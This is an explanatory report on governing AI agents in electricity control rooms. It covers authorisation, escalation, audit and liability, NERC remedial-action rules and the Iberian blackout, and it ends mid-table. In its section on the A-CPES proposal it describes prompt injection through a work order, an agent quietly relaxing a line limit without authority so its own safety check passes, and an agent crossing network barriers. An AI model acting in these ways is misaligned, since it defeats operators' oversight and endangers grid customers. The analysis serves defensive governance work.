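# Governing AI agents in critical infrastructure: authorisation, escalation, audit and liability

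## What AI agents do in infrastructure and what has to be governed

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and takes its own steps towards a goal, including calling other software. Since 2025, grid companies in the United States and China have brought agents into their control rooms, mostly to advise staff. Governing these agents means deciding how much they may do alone, when they must hand over to a person, what they must record and who is liable for harm. The same questions arise in water, gas, telecoms and other critical infrastructure, but electricity has the most detailed rules on delegated and automatic action, so it is the best place to study them.

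### How a grid is run

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. An organisation called the system operator keeps this balance and keeps power flows within the limits of the lines. One system operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), manages 90% of the Texas load and about 1,250 generating units for more than 27 million customers, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

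Operators do this work in a control room staffed day and night. In North America they must hold a certificate from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards. In China they are called dispatchers. An operator can order a power station to cut its output, or disconnect customers to save the rest of the system.

Operators monitor and control the grid through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Sensors in substations measure voltage, current and switch positions, and send readings every few seconds. SCADA also carries commands to equipment, for example to open a circuit breaker a hundred kilometres away. It is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Utilities keep OT and office IT on separate network layers, usually following the Purdue model. The distinction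 between reading measurements and sending commands matters a great deal for AI agents, because only commands change the state of the grid.

The day before delivery, the operator forecasts demand, wind and sunshine, collects offers from power stations and draws up a schedule. On the day, the operator corrects the schedule for forecast errors, in many markets every five minutes. In the last seconds, generators respond to frequency and protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, all without human involvement. *电力如何被调度？* (经济参考报, 2026) reports that China Southern Power Grid plans a similar division between its levels. The day before, main-grid dispatch builds the spare capacity and safety limits of local networks into one overall plan. On the day, local dispatch carries out the plan using preset strategies and handles anomalies.

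The grid must survive the loss of any one element, whether a line, a transformer or a generator, a rule engineers call N-1. Suppose two identical lines run side by side and each can carry 100 megawatts. If one fails, the whole flow moves to the other, so the safe limit for the pair is about 100 megawatts rather than 200. Control-room software therefore runs a contingency analysis, repeatedly removing each element in turn from a model of the grid and checking what would happen. As a result, operators often have to act on an overload that does not exist yet.

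### What makes software an agent

Take a line that carries 104 megawatts on a hot afternoon against a limit of 100. Somebody or something has to relieve it.

A fixed controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote beforehand, such as cutting generator A by 20 megawatts if the flow stays above the limit for ten seconds. It does the same thing every time, and the engineer can test it in advance. An optimiser takes a model of the network, the costs of the power stations and the limits of the lines, and calculates the cheapest set of outputs within those limits. It can adapt to different numbers, but it considers only the options in its model. If the best remedy is to call off some maintenance and return a second line to service, the optimiser will not find it unless somebody included that option. A chatbot will list the options if the operator asks, but it does not carry them out, so the line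 stays overloaded until somebody acts.

An agent receives a goal, such as bringing the line under its limit without cutting off customers, and works out the steps itself. It reads the SCADA measurements, checks which equipment is out for maintenance, picks a remedy and runs a power-flow program to see the effect. If the remedy would violate the N-1 criterion, it tries another. It then either shows the operator a recommendation or sends the command itself. Most of the difficulty in governing agents arises because the steps aren't written in advance, so nobody can test every possible sequence beforehand.

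Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 engineering panel, describes a design from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. The agent checks for overloads and voltage violations, identifies paths for moving power, checks generator settings and then re-runs the contingency analysis on its own recommendation. Conventional power-flow solvers do the arithmetic, which is sensible given PNNL's warning that language models invent data classes and may ignore instructions, for example by answering in the wrong query language. FERC's *Beyond Black Boxes AI Agents That Program the Tools of Grid Planning* (2026), a slide deck on the US federal energy regulator's site, divides the work in the same way for planning studies. The agent plans, calls tools, reads the results and tries again, while existing software does the mathematics.

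Definitions of an AI agent differ in some details. ERCOT's *A Roadmap toward Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (2025), a guest presentation, includes continuous learning. This is unwelcome in a control room because a model that changes while it runs is hard to validate, and the panel in Khuhro's account advised against it. Wang (2026), in *From Generative to Agentic*, a presentation from Amazon's cloud business, places rule-following software, assistants and agents on a single scale where agency rises as human oversight falls. But greater agency does not have to mean less oversight. An agent that finds its own route to a goal can still need a person's approval before the last step, and whoever installs it decides whether it does.

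### What operators use AI for now

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US industry research body, splits the operator's work into making sense of the situation, deciding and acting. Nearly all the AI in control rooms today is used for the first two.

According to ERCOT, a NERC white paper from autumn 2024 on AI in real-time system operations reported that adoption ranged from minimal to full integration. ERCOT's own use was modest in August 2025, with two forecasting tools in operation. One forecast how much charge the batteries on its system held, and the other forecast large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can quickly change how much power they draw. In a typical week the second tool's average error was 6.6%, but it rose to 16% between four and seven in the evening, when solar output fades and a grid has little spare capacity. ERCOT was also developing a detector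 for faulty market prices, because its existing rules had missed some errors for more than six months. ERCOT's paper mentioned language models only as a possible aid to operators that might recommend load shedding (deliberate disconnection of customers) in an emergency. The weaknesses it listed included a lack of safety guardrails and a poor fit with physical principles.

Agents reached production soon afterwards at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO). As reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, CAISO receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours a day. Several cooperating agents now review more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, flag anomalies and monitor critical outages for new risks, while human reviewers make the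 final decisions. These figures come from Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, which sells the system, and he gives no count of the problems the agents missed. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* likewise describes the pilot project as a co-pilot whose suggestions remain advisory.

A case in Hangzhou closely resembles the overloaded line. *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026) is a first-hand account of dispatchers at work there on the city's 24th consecutive day of high temperatures. Load was climbing in one district, and a 220-kilovolt substation risked becoming too heavily loaded. The shift leader typed in the problem, and the agent returned a load map and a plan for moving supply to other routes. The dispatchers then issued the orders themselves. They said they did so at least half an hour sooner than they could have with manual forecasting.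 The company also credits the agent with an 18.2% rise in supply capacity but does not explain how it measured this.

In Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, a dispatch agent has been on trial since February 2026. Every command there needs a safety check, confirmation by a person and a complete log, a dispatcher told 李 (2026), in *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026) reports that people in the Chinese industry expect AI to assist and humans to decide for a long time yet. A team at South China University of Technology is already planning beyond that stage. It proposes to start agents on single tasks, extend them across control desks and finally let them coordinate dispatch from end to end under supervision, widening their powers as they prove reliable. The team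 considers some limits indispensable, including the N-1 check and a way for humans to take over, according to 朱 (2026), in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*.

Other uses are further removed from operating grid equipment. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for planning new grid connections. New York utilities use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service, according to *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026).

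An AI system that never sends a command still needs governing if it filters what human operators see. The dispatch centre for Shenzhen's power grid receives between 20,000 and 30,000 alarms a day. A language model now filters them first, and the number that a dispatcher has to watch has fallen from about 750 a day to fewer than 50, according to 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026). That is probably a real gain, since nobody reads 750 alarms well. But dispatchers can check only the alarms that the model lets through, so they cannot correct it when it filters out a warning they needed.

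The best candidate for an agent that already acts on a live grid without approval is in Xinchang, a county in Zhejiang province. On 12 June 2026, solar output there surged and power began to flow backwards from the local network towards the main grid. A State Grid agent ended the reverse flow by issuing commands to stop hydropower units and changing the operation of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) calls the response instant and the line adjustments automatic, which suggests that no dispatcher had to approve them. Approval may still have been required, because the Xiong'an agent also issues commands and a person confirms each one. The Xinchang agent learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and its lines are local ones, well below the voltages at which a mistake could spread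 across a region.

Shenzhen is a second, weaker candidate. A model was added to its automatic restoration of 10-kilovolt equipment this year, and supply now returns in 1.5 minutes on average. 科技日报 does not say what the model contributes or whether anyone approves each step. Power networks restored supply automatically by fixed rules long before language models existed, so the speed alone is little evidence of what the agent does.

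### Four questions and four kinds of rule

Authorisation concerns what an agent may read, decide and do without further permission. The limit on this is called the authorisation boundary. It can include an operating envelope, which is a set of numerical limits within which the agent need not ask each time. For example, an agent may be allowed to lower generator A's output by up to 20 megawatts but not to open a breaker. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, suggest setting the boundary according to how serious the consequences could be. A good deal of automation may be acceptable for a customer's energy report, while autonomous protection of equipment may need fallback and manual modes.

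An agent must escalate when an action is beyond its permission. The escalation path specifies when the agent must stop, who takes over, how fast, and what happens if nobody answers. Even if every command needs confirmation, the dispatcher may be busy with another fault when a line is fifteen minutes from overheating. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the agent then waits, acts or returns the equipment to a fail-safe state, the known safe condition for when control is lost.

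An audit trail is a set of records that lets an outsider reconstruct what information an agent received, what it decided and did, and under whose authority it acted. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says most utilities could not reconstruct these details for their AI systems. New York's regulator is starting with a more basic requirement, that utilities report on their use of AI twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026).

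Liability rules determine who pays when an agent causes harm, whether the utility, the vendor, the model's developer or perhaps the operator who approved the action. In Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?*, Gao Hongchao, who works on a Chinese national project on virtual power plants, says that current law cannot assign responsibility for such tools' errors and that AI mostly assists decisions in dispatch.

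Few rules directly address these questions for AI. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expected standards to fall behind adoption. Governance therefore relies mostly on rules that regulators and companies wrote for people and simpler machines.

Grid codes are the binding technical rules for connecting to and operating an electricity network. They are the most useful guide to authorisation because they already govern equipment that acts before any person could approve it.

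Market rules cover bids, prices and payment, and through these they affect physical plant. 经济参考报 reports that southern China's regional market began formal operation on 24 October 2026 with 290,000 participants, and that its results increasingly determine how power stations and other resources run. An agent that only writes bids can therefore change what a power station does without access to SCADA.

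Data-sharing agreements determine who may read a household's meter or control its battery. They matter most to an aggregator, a company that controls many small devices and offers them to the grid or the market as a single resource. China Southern's region had about 87 gigawatts of distributed solar in September 2026. In 经济参考报's report on a power-industry forum in Haikou, a manager at one of the group's subsidiaries says that, among other difficulties, operators cannot see what such sources are doing or get instructions through to them.

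Cyber-security policy controls which software may connect to operational technology. In North America, the main rules are NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards. ERCOT wrote in 2025 that some of the standards' definitions may need revision before grid operators can properly use cloud computing, on which many large AI models run. EPRI is exploring models with downloadable weights that utilities can run on their own premises when no outside connection is acceptable.

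## How grid codes approve automatic protection schemes

Protective relays act without human approval on single pieces of equipment, such as a faulty line. Remedial action schemes do so across a wider area. Henneberg and Erwin, engineers at two western US utilities, give the official definition in their paper *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*: a scheme that detects "predetermined system conditions" and automatically takes corrective actions, such as cutting generation, cutting off load or reconfiguring the network. They counted 552 such schemes in North America around 2016, about half of them in the west.

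A scheme can be a cheaper alternative to building a new line. The N-1 rule limits a pair of identical lines to what one of them can carry. If a scheme can cut generation almost instantly when one line fails, the operator can load the pair more heavily. But the grid then depends on the scheme, which may fail to act or may act unnecessarily.

### The approval procedure in North America

FERC's *Order No. 837* (2017) approved the current rules, reliability standard PRC-012-2. FERC had ruled the previous version unenforceable, partly because it left each region to create its own review process. That version also assigned reviews to the regional bodies that audit compliance, which FERC saw as a possible conflict of interest.

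NERC's new standard, *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), sets deadlines and divides the work among the scheme's owner, the reliability coordinator (which oversees the grid across a wide area in real time) and the planning coordinator (which studies the grid years ahead).

| Duty | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the design for review | Owner | Before the scheme enters service, changes function or retires |
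| Review it and reply in writing | Reliability coordinator | Four full calendar months, or an agreed schedule |
| Resolve every reliability issue the review finds | Owner | Before the scheme enters service, changes function or retires |
| Re-evaluate the scheme | Planning coordinator | At least every five full calendar years |
| Analyse each operation, and each failure to operate | Owner | 120 full calendar days, or an agreed schedule |
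| Submit a corrective action plan | Owner | Six full calendar months after a deficiency comes to light |
| Carry out a functional test | Owner | At least every six full calendar years, or twelve for "limited impact" schemes |
| Update the database of schemes | Reliability coordinator | At least every twelve full calendar months |

The owner's submission must cover the conditions that trigger the scheme, the actions it takes, its logic and settings, and the technical studies behind it. If a device that runs the scheme also does another job, such as SCADA, the owner must show that taking the device out for maintenance does not make the scheme unreliable. The reliability coordinator, which makes the final decision, then checks, among other things, that the scheme will not interfere with other schemes nearby. NERC chose this reviewer because it sees the widest area and is less likely to have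 a stake in the project.

Two of the tests concern faults in the scheme itself. If a single faulty component sets the scheme off by mistake, the grid must stay stable, without cascading failures or overloaded equipment, and voltages must stay within their limits. If a single component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still meet the standards' performance requirements. Owners can meet these tests by duplicating components, requiring two out of three devices to agree, or arranging to cut more generation than necessary in case one unit does not respond. Both tests exclude limited-impact schemes, which are those that cannot cause or contribute to a cascade, a voltage collapse or similar instability, whether they act wrongly or fail to act.

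The planning coordinator repeats these studies because the grid keeps changing after a scheme is installed. Engineers may have designed a scheme to disconnect a district that used 50 megawatts. If the district now uses 90, a mistaken operation would cause a larger outage than reviewers accepted when they approved the scheme.

NERC also defines which changes to a scheme need a new review. Replacing a relay with a newer one that performs the same functions does not need one, but using the newer relay to add logic does. Lowering the flow at which a scheme arms itself from 500 to 450 megawatts does not need a new review either, provided nothing else changes.

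### One event, from trip to review

Suppose a power plant supplies a city over two lines, each with a safe limit of 500 megawatts. NERC describes a similar layout, but the numbers here are invented. The plant has five 160-megawatt units, and the protection scheme arms itself whenever the combined flow exceeds 500 megawatts. When the plant runs at its full 800 megawatts, each line carries 400 and the scheme is armed.

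Lightning strikes one of the lines, and relays open its breakers. All 800 megawatts move to the other line, 300 more than it can safely carry. The scheme's controller receives a signal that the first line is open and sends trip commands to two of the five units. Their breakers open about a fifth of a second after the strike, removing 320 megawatts and leaving 480 on the remaining line, just within its limit. The operators learn of it from their screens. PRC-012-2 does not prescribe a speed, and the reliability coordinator judges at the design stage whether the timing suits the scheme's purpose.

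The owner has until 29 September to analyse the event. It must establish whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, and whether the scheme responded as designed, solved the problem and had any harmful side effects. Suppose the records show that a third unit also tripped because of a wiring error. The line was safe, but the grid lost another 160 megawatts unnecessarily. The owner has to report this deficiency to the reliability coordinator. If it does so on 29 September, its corrective action plan is due by the end of March.

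If the analysis finds no deficiency, the owner keeps it as evidence for the next audit and can also count the event as a functional test of the parts that operated.

### Who may give orders

Under its rules on human authority, NERC certifies operators rather than approving each response, so a certified operator can order a remedy that nobody has studied in advance. Standard PER-003 requires control-room operators to hold a NERC certificate. Under TOP-001, power plants and distribution companies must follow a transmission operator's instructions. Under IRO-001, all three must follow the reliability coordinator's instructions. A recipient may refuse only if the instruction is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements, and must then report that it cannot comply.

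Great Britain also routes orders through named people. Unless its Grid Code specifies otherwise, instructions to network companies and large directly connected customers pass between a control engineer at the system operator, NESO, and a responsible engineer or operator at the recipient (NESO, 2026).

An agent that chooses its own remedy and sends the command itself fits neither the rules for remedial action schemes nor those for certified operators. Its responses are not predetermined, so it may fall outside the definition of a remedial action scheme, and it cannot take the operator certification exam. This problem goes away if a certified operator approves each command, because the operator then gives the order. That is a practical reason to keep a human in the loop, however good the agent is.

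### The European rules

In the EU, Regulation 2017/1485 makes each transmission system operator responsible for the security of its own area. A companion law, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), requires each operator to have a system defence plan with automatic schemes against low frequency, high frequency and voltage collapse. If frequency falls far enough, for example, relays disconnect customers in steps, and network companies must avoid adding intentional delay. The plan may use only necessary measures, and these must not themselves cause an emergency or a blackout.

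The system operator can also order a plant to hold a certain output, or disconnect it. Plants covered by the plan must carry out such orders without undue delay. After disconnecting a plant or large customer in this way, the operator must report the reasons and effects to its regulator within 30 days. The American rule, PRC-012-2, allows 120 days, but it covers automatic operations rather than an operator's decision, as the European rule does.

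Regulation 2016/631 specifies what a generating plant must do at the point where it connects to the grid, such as staying connected while frequency and voltage vary within set ranges. Under Regulation 2017/1485, an owner must give notice before changing a plant's technical capabilities in a way that could affect compliance with the operating rules. The system operator can also demand compliance tests at any time in the plant's life, particularly after a modification.

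Rules of this kind apply whatever controls the plant. Britain's code makes this explicit for one fast response to changes in frequency, which NESO's definitions allow a plant to produce with "any viable control technology". A wind farm run by an AI agent has the same obligations as one run by a fixed controller, and its owner gets no exemption if the agent disconnects it at the wrong moment. Regulators don't have to amend such rules each time the technology changes, but they must describe the required behaviour properly and check that plants deliver it, and neither happened in Spain.

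### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the official investigation, reports that the blackout affected more than 50 million people. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published its final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel found no single cause, but the central problem was controlling voltage.

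Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without delivering net energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power.

Spain's rules for renewable plants specified the wrong behaviour. Most of these plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A solar farm that absorbed 20 units of reactive power at full output would absorb only 10 at half output, even if the voltage was already too high. Spain had for many years required plants to be able to control voltage but had never used this capability, according to EPRI (2025). The system operator was due to start using it in the last quarter of 2025.

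Conventional power stations were required to keep their reactive power in line with a reference value at least 75% of the time, and several fell short. The rule did not specify how they should respond to sudden changes, and they faced no penalty for missing the target. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish system operator, stated that its daily calculations always assumed that every plant met its obligations. pv magazine reports that Red Eléctrica's operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

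The voltage limits for disconnection made the problem worse. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on when they entered service. Some plants had protection set to trip at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or to trip instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

The main generation losses occurred within about twenty seconds, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more across several provinces a second later. Each loss removed generators that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants tripped. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines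 to France and Morocco had disconnected.

The automatic defence plans worked as designed but made no difference. Their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, where disconnecting customers restores the balance. In this case the voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers tends to raise it further. The EU regulation is similarly limited. Its two specific measures against voltage collapse both deal with low voltage, and anything else comes under a general category that is optional for each operator.

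UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* reports the panel's finding that even much higher inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. Too little inertia in Spain had been a popular explanation for the blackout.

The blackout showed a risk of manual control as well as the risks of automation. At 12:32 only about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected. Operators switched the reactors by hand and had disconnected some of them a few minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. They did not have time to connect the rest. The panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically.

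Records of the Iberian blackout were also poor. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that in October 2025 the panel still did not know why most of the plants in the last wave had tripped. Red Eléctrica lacked the information to assess how automatic disconnection of customers had worked on local networks. The panel now wants companies to be able to supply standardised data within 24 hours of a major event.

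PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that Spain changed its voltage-control procedure on 12 June 2025 so that renewable plants could help control voltage. The panel that investigated the blackout urged regulators to check whether their rules work and to back them with incentives and penalties. Its recommendations are voluntary, and it did not assign liability. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, denies wrongdoing.

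### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

One objection to using PRC-012-2 as a model is that a remedial action scheme has fixed logic and an agent does not. In the two-line example, each line is open or closed and the scheme is armed or not, so an engineer can test all eight combinations. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences, even if the state of the grid and the wording of its instructions stay the same. A language model may also respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once is weaker evidence than it is for a relay.

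This objection is largely right, but it overstates how thoroughly existing schemes are tested. NERC accepts that an end-to-end test may not be feasible for many of them and lets owners test one segment at a time. Engineers can test all of a controller's logic, but they can only simulate its effect on the grid. The protection devices that disconnected Spanish power plants also followed simple settings, and although each would probably have been easy to test on its own, together they helped cause a blackout in two countries.

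The standard's study of mistaken operation transfers best to agents. A planner can study whether the grid would survive the sudden loss of 320 megawatts without knowing why the scheme tripped the two units. The same study would therefore work for an agent that could trip only those two units. If the agent could trip any of the five, the planner would have to assume that it might trip all 800 megawatts at the worst possible moment. PRC-012-2 covers only the failure of a single component, which is too lenient for an agent, because one bad judgement could lead it to misuse all its permissions at once.

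This suggests limiting an agent's operating envelope to actions that the grid could survive even if the agent took all of them wrongly. The agent could still fail to act, a danger that matters as soon as operators load their lines more heavily because they rely on the agent.

The rules on modifications transfer less well to AI agents. A change to a scheme's logic needs a new review, which can take four months. Replacing the model inside an agent may change its responses everywhere, so a strict reading would require a review for every new version. Utilities would then have to stay on old versions for long periods, which may not be a bad thing in a control room. A change to the arming level alone needs no review, presumably because the drafters had in mind engineers who change a setting every few years. This leaves a loophole, because an agent with permission to adjust that level could decide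 when a scheme was ready to cut off 320 megawatts, arguably without anyone having reviewed the agent.

In 2025 and 2026, no regulator appears to have proposed adding AI control to a grid code. New rules that mention AI treat it as a consumer of electricity. In July 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file, by the end of the year, one or more standards on the risks from large computing sites. NERC's proposed definition of such sites includes those used for AI training and deployment, according to a compliance presentation by PJM (2026), a large US grid operator. In Northern Ireland, SONI's *SPID_03_2025 Large Demand Customers FRT Modification* (2026) proposes requirements for how large consumers perform during network faults, after data centres in Ireland responded to faults in ways that worried the system operators.

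## A proposal to authorise goals instead of single actions

Researchers have gone further than regulators and proposed rules for AI agents that control a grid. The most complete proposal comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *A-CPES* (agentic AI in cyber-physical energy systems). They argue that grid rules authorise single actions fixed in advance, such as an order, a switching step or a setting. An agent receives a goal and chooses its actions while it runs, so a list of approved actions cannot cover what it will do. They therefore propose that utilities authorise goals within limits and write the rules before the agents start work.

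This diagnosis applies better to equipment than to people, because an operator's certificate already covers judgement rather than single actions. A-CPES is, in effect, an attempt to write that judgement down for software.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It says that the few existing prototypes work on simulators, though the Xiong'an trial is at least a partial exception, since it takes place on a real grid. *Grid-Agent* (2025), which presents one of these prototypes, describes it as an exploration rather than a finished product.

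### The work an agent would take over

An optimiser finds the cheapest schedule for the problem it receives. Dispatchers decide which problem to pose and what to do if it has no solution. Zhang and colleagues expect wind and solar power to make this work more frequent, while the number of licensed dispatchers cannot grow as fast. They divide the work into seven segments:

1. **Accept the goal.** A dispatcher asks the agent to keep a district supplied at the lowest cost, and the agent links this to the relevant procedures and market rules.
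2. **Gather context.** The agent decides which measurements, maintenance plans, weather forecasts and market data it needs, and reads them.
3. **Pose the problem.** It chooses what to optimise, and what to do if no schedule satisfies every limit.
4. **Run the tools.** It combines forecasting programs, solvers and simulators.
5. **Execute.** It turns the solution into switching operations in a safe order and corrects itself against the results.
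6. **Delegate.** It arranges extra supply or lower demand with other dispatch centres, aggregators and customers.
7. **Remember.** It keeps what worked for later cycles.

Each cycle passes through six layers of the energy system: equipment, measurement, communications, models, the dispatch organisation and the market. Engineers and regulators set the boundaries of each layer beforehand, such as the N-1 rule for equipment and the separation of control and office networks for communications. Conventional automation stays inside one layer or uses fixed connections between layers. An agent decides as it goes what to read, which tools to combine and whom to involve, so these boundaries do not contain it.

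### Where a person checks the work

The loop "closes" where the agent's output takes effect without a person in between. A-CPES allows five possibilities.

| Mode | Where the output takes effect | What the person does | Timescale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Nowhere | Reads the results | Any | Monitoring |
| Advice | Dispatch organisation | Decides on every result | Hours to days | Day-ahead plans |
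| Approval | Planning models | Checks selected stages | Minutes to hours | Rescheduling during the day |
| Envelope | Equipment | Sets limits and takes over if the agent leaves them | Seconds to minutes | Voltage control, battery scheduling |
| Negotiation | Market | Audits afterwards | Settlement cycle | An aggregator's portfolio |

The choice depends on how much information the decision needs from different layers, how hard an error would be to reverse and how long a person has to react. Protective relays and the first automatic response to frequency changes stay outside the agent's control loop because they have to be predictable and testable.

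"Approval" here means that a person samples the agent's work at certain stages, which is not a human in the loop in the strict sense. The agents at CAISO and in Xiong'an belong under "advice", since a person decides on every result.

Zhang and colleagues consider advice too slow for rescheduling during the day, when a dispatcher would have to understand and act on each result within fifteen minutes. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of how long dispatchers need. The Hangzhou dispatchers, who worked with advice, still reported saving time.

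### Eight predicted failures

The authors predict eight failures and call these predictions falsifiable, but most would be hard to refute because the authors give no failure rates. They included a failure only if it would largely disappear in a simpler system, where a controller is trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen, and a filter forces its actions back within limits. The list therefore shows what agents add to the risks of automation, but it cannot show that agents are riskier overall.

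Two of the failures start with what the agent reads. To find out when a line will return from maintenance, it may search office email, which crosses the barrier between OT and office IT. The agent becomes more useful as it crosses more of these barriers. It can also treat the text it reads as a command. If an attacker adds a sentence to a work order stating that a line's limit is now 130 megawatts, the agent may use that limit in its plans. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

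The agent may also choose too crude a simulator. For example, a fast power-flow approximation that ignores reactive power would miss a voltage problem like the one in Spain. The agent's plan may also end in a safe state but pass through an unsafe one. Suppose lines A and B share a flow of 90 megawatts, each can carry 100, and the agent plans to replace A with line C. If it opens A before it closes C, line B briefly carries all 90 megawatts alone and a single fault would black out the district, even though the final arrangement meets the N-1 rule.

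Other problems build up over time. An agent that has reduced the load on a line forty times by stopping the same hydropower plant may make this its standard practice, even though nobody approved it and no alarm went off. An agent may also gain autonomy through its performance in ordinary weeks and then have to use it in a heatwave with two lines out of service.

The two remaining failures, the ones starred in the paper, are easiest to see with numbers. The numbers used here are invented.

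### A limit relaxed without authority

A district needs 260 megawatts, but its local power stations can supply only 150 and the line into the district can carry only 100. An optimiser reports that no schedule meets demand within these limits. A dispatcher then has to choose between disconnecting 10 megawatts of customers, cancelling some maintenance and, with the right authority, temporarily running the line above its normal limit.

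An agent with the goal of finding a workable schedule can raise the line's limit from 100 to 110 megawatts in its own model and solve the problem again. The schedule now works, with 150 megawatts from local stations and 110 over the line. If the safety check takes its limits from the agent's model, it compares 110 with 110 and passes the schedule. If a reinforcement-learning controller had sent 110 megawatts down the line, the check would have compared 110 with the original limit of 100 and reported a violation. The decision to raise the limit belonged to the dispatcher, but the agent made it and the check did not detect it.

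Zhang and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that such a relaxation is undetectable. Detection depends on where the check gets its limits. If SCADA alarms use a separate database that the agent cannot change, an alarm sounds once the flow passes 100, although by then the agent has acted. Utilities can deal with much of this problem by storing the official limits where the agent cannot change them.

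### One battery promised to two buyers

A battery can supply 10 megawatts for one hour. The system operator's agent needs reserve between six and seven in the evening, and an aggregator's agent promises it the battery. A second agent at the aggregator promises the same 10 megawatts for the same hour to the local network company, to relieve a transformer. Each promise looks valid by itself, but together they commit 20 megawatts from a battery that can supply only 10.

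Suppose the system operator holds 50 megawatts of reserve in case its largest generator fails, 40 from power stations and 10 from the battery. The generator fails at twenty past six, when the battery is already discharging for the local network company. Only 40 megawatts of extra power arrive, and the operator may have to disconnect customers to close the gap. Operators rarely call on their full reserve, so the error could go unnoticed for months.

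People can also sell the same thing twice, but agents make this harder to prevent because they choose their partners at run time and no contract sets out the whole chain beforehand. Plants that serve several markets, such as those that produce both heat and electricity, are especially exposed to this risk.

### Six governance modules

The central module replaces the list of approved actions with an authorisation in four parts, shown here for the district that needs 260 megawatts:

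- The **problem family** defines which problems the agent may pose, such as the cheapest schedule for this district over the next four hours.
- The **relaxation set** defines which limits it may loosen when there is no solution, and how far. If it may raise the line's limit to 105 megawatts for fifteen minutes, it can supply 255 of the 260 megawatts and must leave the remaining 5 to a dispatcher.
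- The **trajectory envelope** sets limits for every step of a plan, including the intermediate ones. It would forbid opening line A before closing line C.
- The **commitment quota** caps what the agent may promise or contract with others, for example 10 megawatts of battery capacity per evening.

The proposal is an enlarged operating envelope, since most of it limits what the agent may do while pursuing its goal. This is a strength because engineers can review and test such limits. The relaxation set is probably the most useful part, because it requires a utility to decide, while operations are normal, which limits can be relaxed.

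A veto outside the agent checks the problem the agent poses rather than the action it takes, because the agent oversteps its authority when it poses the problem. The veto would reject the district's problem as soon as the agent posed it with a limit of 110.

Capability-closure analysis covers everything the agent's tools can achieve in combination. An agent with permission to raise a power station's output and to change the level at which a protection scheme arms itself could load a pair of lines beyond what one of them could carry alone while the scheme is unarmed, even though each permission may look harmless separately. Twenty tools form more than a million combinations, and the paper gives no method for analysing them. A planner could avoid checking each combination by extending PRC-012-2's study of mistaken operation to all the agent's permissions at once.

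Provenance labels mark each piece of information with its source and network zone. The module blocks information from crossing zones and treats text differently from measurements. This deals with the office email, but it also limits the agent's ability to gather context across layers, which Zhang and colleagues regard as the main thing an agent contributes.

A commitment ledger ties every promise to a specific physical quantity, so it would reject the second promise of the battery. It works only if all buyers and sellers, including rival aggregators, use the same ledger. The proposal does not specify who would run it.

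The last module covers records and handover to staff. It stores the agent's inputs, the documents it retrieved, the model version and the random seed, so that an investigator can rerun the decision. A utility that rents its model would need the vendor to keep old versions available.

### Autonomy levels and the evidence for them

A-CPES treats autonomy as a setting, similar to a relay's. Each level adds to what the utility has authorised at the level below.

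| Level | What the utility authorises | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | No agent | None |
| A1, read-only | What the agent may retrieve | Complete source labels, and decisions that others can replay |
| A2, advisory | Which problems it may pose | An explanation for why staff accepted or rejected its advice |
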